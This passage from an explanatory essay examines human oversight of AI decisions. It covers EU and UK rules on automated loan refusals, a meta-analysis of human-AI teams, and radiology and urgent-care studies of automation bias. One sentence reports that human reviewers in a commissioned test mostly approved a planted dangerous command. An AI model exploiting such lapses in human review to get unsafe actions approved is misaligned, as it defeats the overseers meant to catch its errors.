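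### No minimum accuracy, and no comparison with people

| Text | May the agent refuse a loan by itself? | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under one of three exceptions | No figure |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Usually, with safeguards | No figure |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Not prohibited, but people must be able to oversee and override the agent | "Appropriate", with no figure |
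| IMDA's advice on human oversight | Probably not, but the advice is voluntary | No figure |

None of these provisions requires the lender to compare the agent's accuracy with that of its loan officers. The American insurance rules and Utah's contract with Doctronic don't set a minimum accuracy. The Act doesn't make loan officers' accuracy the test of what is "appropriate" under Article 15, though a regulator might well consider it.

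It would be hard to choose a single accuracy figure for a law that covers both loans and border control. For loans, the figure would also be hard to check, because lenders only see whether the applicants they approved repay (a problem known as selective labels).

Because the law doesn't require a comparison of accuracy, a lender can obey it and make more mistakes. Suppose again that 30 of the agent's 300 refusals are wrong. Officers review all 300 properly and overturn 12 of the 30 wrong refusals, but also 27 of the 270 right ones. Wrong decisions rise from 30 to 45. Article 22 still has a purpose, because it protects individuals from decisions in which nobody considered their case, and 12 people who deserved a loan now get one. Whether that is worth 27 bad loans depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the lender and the borrower. A bad loan may leave the borrower with a debt she can't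 repay.

### Can overseers catch the errors?

Critics often object that Article 14 relies on people to catch mistakes they frequently miss. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still be affected by it. In the test Anthropic commissioned, most paid testers approved a planted dangerous command, even though their task was to review commands.

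More accurate agents may make human review harder. If 1% of the agent's refusals are wrong and an officer reviews 15 a day, she sees a wrong one about every seven working days. She has to stay alert through about a hundred files to catch it, while the correct refusals lead her to expect the agent to be right.

The EU AI Act doesn't rely on human overseers alone. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including the one on accuracy, have been met. Specialists interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that oversight isn't meant to be a catch-all. A loan officer can be useful even if she predicts repayment no better than the AI agent does. An applicant may tell her that a debt on the record belongs to someone else with the same name, or she may stop the agent after noticing that it has begun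 refusing everyone from one town.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that they will catch the agent's ordinary mistakes. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives a regulator something to enforce. If a lender planted wrong refusals among an officer's files and she confirmed nearly all of them, the lender would struggle to call her oversight effective. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a lender to run that test.

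## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

To find out whether loan officers improve an agent's decisions, a lender would need to measure, on the same applications, how often the officers are right alone, how often the agent is, and how often the officers are right when they see the agent's answer. Few organisations collect all three, but researchers have done so in more than a hundred experiments.

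### The average of 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only original experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that reported enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 results because many tested several versions of a task.

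Some experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

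| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Whichever was better, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People, where they beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI, where it beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

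On the 10-point test, working with AI would raise people's scores by 6.4 points on average, but leave them 2.3 points below whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. People working with AI did worse on decision tasks, in which they choose from fixed options, than on creation tasks such as writing text or making images. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

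The averages are a poor forecast for any one employer, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the −0.23.

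Two tasks from a single study show why it matters which side is stronger. Participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, only one of the two is right on 48% of the hotel reviews. Participants working with the AI must then have answered about six in ten of those reviews correctly, whereas always following the AI would have given them seven in ten. On the bird pictures where only one of the two was right, participants must have answered almost nine in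 ten correctly.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore provides good evidence about people who review an AI's recommendations, but little about agents that decide some cases alone and escalate the rest.

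### What newer experiments change

Most experiments with large language models came too late for the meta-analysis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians, some with access to GPT-4, worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores for diagnostic reasoning as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it, and so about 14 points above those who had it.

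This is more like the hotel review task than the bird task. As models improve, they will probably beat people on more tasks, and in the meta-analysis joint work did worst where the AI alone beat people.

Newer AI can still help physicians do better than they do alone. In the 2026 simulation *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with live AI help and 65% without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 22.6. This supports the meta-analysis's finding that people with AI help do better than people alone, but it doesn't show that physicians should have the final say.

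### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) gives the most detailed explanation of why joint work disappoints. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray. At random, they were also shown the AI's estimated probabilities of various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and didn't use clinical histories.

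In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same cases under all four conditions, so the researchers could see how the AI's prediction changed her judgment of a particular case. The readings were at least two weeks apart to make her less likely to remember the prediction.

Five experienced chest specialists, separate from both the AI and the participants, set the standard of correctness. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this expert panel rather than with a later outcome. Agarwal and colleagues note that many chest conditions have no definitive test. Other ways of building the standard gave similar results.

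The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by risk. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. Clinical histories, however, reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

The average hid gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

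$$\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{1-p_{\text{final}}} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{1-p_{\text{own}}}.$$

$p_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's estimate before seeing the AI's, and $p_{\text{final}}$ is her estimate afterwards. $L$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as how many times more likely its prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have $b = d = 1$. The radiologists had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The researchers call this automation neglect. Automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, because their estimates would move in the right direction, though not far enough.

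The harm came from radiologists counting the same evidence twice. The AI and the radiologists look at the same X-ray, so the radiologists' own estimates already include part of what the AI detected. $L$ should measure only what the AI adds, but the radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were entirely new.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and for one patient the radiologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. If she treats the AI as independent, its estimate looks like strong evidence, with $L = 6$, and at the weights above she raises her own to about 32%. But suppose only 15% of patients with these two estimates have the condition, because the AI often gives middling estimates for harmless shadows that radiologists rightly discount. Then she should have lowered her estimate to 15%.

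Agarwal and colleagues calculated that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, the AI's predictions increased radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% where radiologists would move the right way without going too far, the predictions reduced average error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where radiologists risked going too far, the predictions increased it by 0.032. Across all assessments, the predictions barely changed average error.

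Another experiment on AI advice, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found automation neglect. In the X-ray experiment, however, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

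### Giving each case to one side

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a rule assigned each case, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate way of assigning cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 a case compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided.

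Dividing the cases between the AI and radiologists worked better than having them work together on each case. When the AI was confident, it was more accurate than radiologists who had seen its prediction, because they only partly adjusted their own assessments towards it. When the AI was unsure, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them less accurate. A company whose reviewers make the same mistakes could use the agent's confidence to choose which cases to escalate, then hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has given theirs.

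This was a calculation from measured performance, and no radiologist worked under the rule. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew that only unclear cases reached them. The calculation also considered one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist and AI together. AI scores don't always worsen readers' performance, as the Swedish screening trial suggests.

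### K Health's recommendations at Cedars-Sinai

An AI system at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic in California, withholds its advice from the physician in some uncertain cases. The technology company K Health built the system, which questions patients by chat, reads their medical records, and recommends diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees every patient by video and makes the decisions. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues studied 461 visits from June and July 2024 in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025). All the visits were for common respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.

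The AI and the physician agreed on everything in 262 visits. Four experienced physicians acted as adjudicators, scoring all 199 visits with a disagreement and a random 85 of the others. Two of them independently reviewed each visit, spending about 20 minutes on it, and a third joined when their scores were far apart. After weighting to represent all 461 visits, the results were:

| Adjudicators' rating | AI | Physicians |
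|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

In the other 67.9% of visits, both received the same score. The AI more often followed medical guidelines and detected warning signs, while the physicians were better at adapting to what they learned during the visit. Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* gives the example of a patient with COVID-19 who reports shortness of breath. The AI might send her to the emergency room based on her answers, but a physician could recognise ordinary congestion.

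These ratings exclude the 133 visits in which the AI withheld its advice, about 21% of those with complete records. It does this when the probability that a patient needs the emergency department is in a middle range, and suggests only that the physician consider sending the patient there. Shahriar notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that the AI's confidence was too low in a fifth of cases, even though the researchers had selected simple complaints.

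Leaving out these visits probably makes the AI look better, but may not explain its whole lead. If the AI had been forced to give advice in all of them, its overall share of optimal ratings would have fallen to the physicians' 67.1% only if fewer than about 29% of that advice was optimal. This assumes physicians did as well in the withheld visits as elsewhere, but they may have done better or worse, and the adjudicators didn't score those visits.

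The study also can't show whether the AI helped the physicians, because they had to scroll down to see its recommendations and nobody recorded whether they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this "the major uncertainty of this study" in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). The physicians' scores therefore combine people working with the AI and people working without it.

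K Health funded the study and runs the clinic jointly with Cedars-Sinai. Its employees helped analyse the data and conduct the adjudication, and the adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI. University and hospital researchers designed the study and wrote the conclusions. The scoring may also have favoured the AI because the top rating required following guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into the system. In 114 of the 199 visits with a disagreement, the first two adjudicators' scores differed enough to require a third adjudicator, so even experts evidently found it hard to say which decision was right.

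*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, this agreement rate may partly reflect the AI's influence on them, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve.

### When researchers make the advice wrong

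*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. One group received language-model advice containing errors, and the other received error-free advice. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the advice. According to the trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the assessors who graded the diagnoses didn't know which group each physician was in. This design isolates the harm done by errors in the advice, but it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better without AI.

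An earlier experiment on reading mammograms shows how large that harm can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, though the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

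| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right on 70% of those 40 mammograms. At the accuracies in the table, very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71%, barely better than the suggestions, and inexperienced ones on about 62%. A real product might be wrong far less than 30% of the time, which would reduce the total harm.

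The form of the advice may partly explain why these radiologists trusted the AI too much while those in the X-ray experiment gave it too little weight. Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite category after ten correct suggestions in a row, while Agarwal's saw a probability. People who underweight good advice on average can also still follow bad advice in particular cases.

The bias also appears outside radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to check. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which some of the AI's suggestions were unsafe. Physicians changed their prescribed doses in 46% of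 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Those whose first doses were far from the group's average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe suggestion, so a hospital couldn't use unusual first doses to identify the most vulnerable physicians.

Evidence from routine care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which physicians who received a chatbot's assessment wrote clinical notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

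Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. As with the finance officers' overrides, the drop alone doesn't show whether the radiologists had good reason to trust the AI more or were checking it less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which makes a serious decline in care less likely, but few individual reading errors would show up in death rates.

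### Measuring the quality of joint work

Let $A$ be the accuracy of the AI alone, $H$ that of people alone, and $J$ that of the two together, all on the same $N$ cases. The gain over the better party is $J$ minus the larger of $A$ and $H$, and complementarity means that this is positive. If each person answers before and after seeing the AI's answer, the two gains can also be counted case by case:

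$$J - H = \frac{\text{errors corrected} - \text{errors introduced}}{N}, \qquad J - A = \frac{\text{correct overrides} - \text{incorrect overrides}}{N}.$$

A correct override replaces a wrong AI answer with a right one, and an incorrect override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, giving a first diagnosis and then a final one after seeing the AI's. In their final diagnoses they corrected 384 errors and introduced 46, which raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points.

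Clinicians using the AI were at best slightly more accurate than the AI alone. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their first one, and were right in 33 of those 104. The other counts allow at most five more correct overrides. In another 33 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but the clinician then changed it to a wrong one. The clinicians could therefore have beaten the AI by at most five cases in 1,300, or 0.4 percentage points. They probably did worse, because the AI was likely right in some of the 71 cases where they rejected its diagnosis and were wrong.

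When an agent decides some cases itself and escalates the rest, the result depends on how accurate each side is on each group of cases. With $e$ again standing for the escalation rate, let $a_e$ and $h_e$ be the accuracy of the agent and of people on the escalated cases, and $a_k$ and $h_k$ their accuracy on the cases the agent keeps. Then

$$J - A = e\,(h_e - a_e), \qquad J - H = (1-e)\,(a_k - h_k).$$

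Complementarity requires people to be more accurate than the agent on the cases they receive, and the agent to be more accurate than people on the cases it keeps. In the expense claims example at the start, the system's accuracy is $0.2 \times (80 - 72) = 1.6$ points higher than the agent's and $0.8 \times (97 - 90) = 5.6$ points higher than the finance staff's.

At Cedars-Sinai, $e$ was about 21%, but neither $h_e$ nor $a_e$ is known. Adjudicators could score the physicians' decisions in the 133 withheld visits and the recommendations the AI would have made. That would measure the physicians' share of optimal decisions to within about 8 percentage points. If that share were 15 points higher than the AI's, sending those visits to physicians would add about 3 points to the clinic's overall share, compared with letting the AI decide everything. The clinic could also randomly choose whether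 physicians see the AI's recommendation in such cases, since $h_e$ may be higher when they don't.
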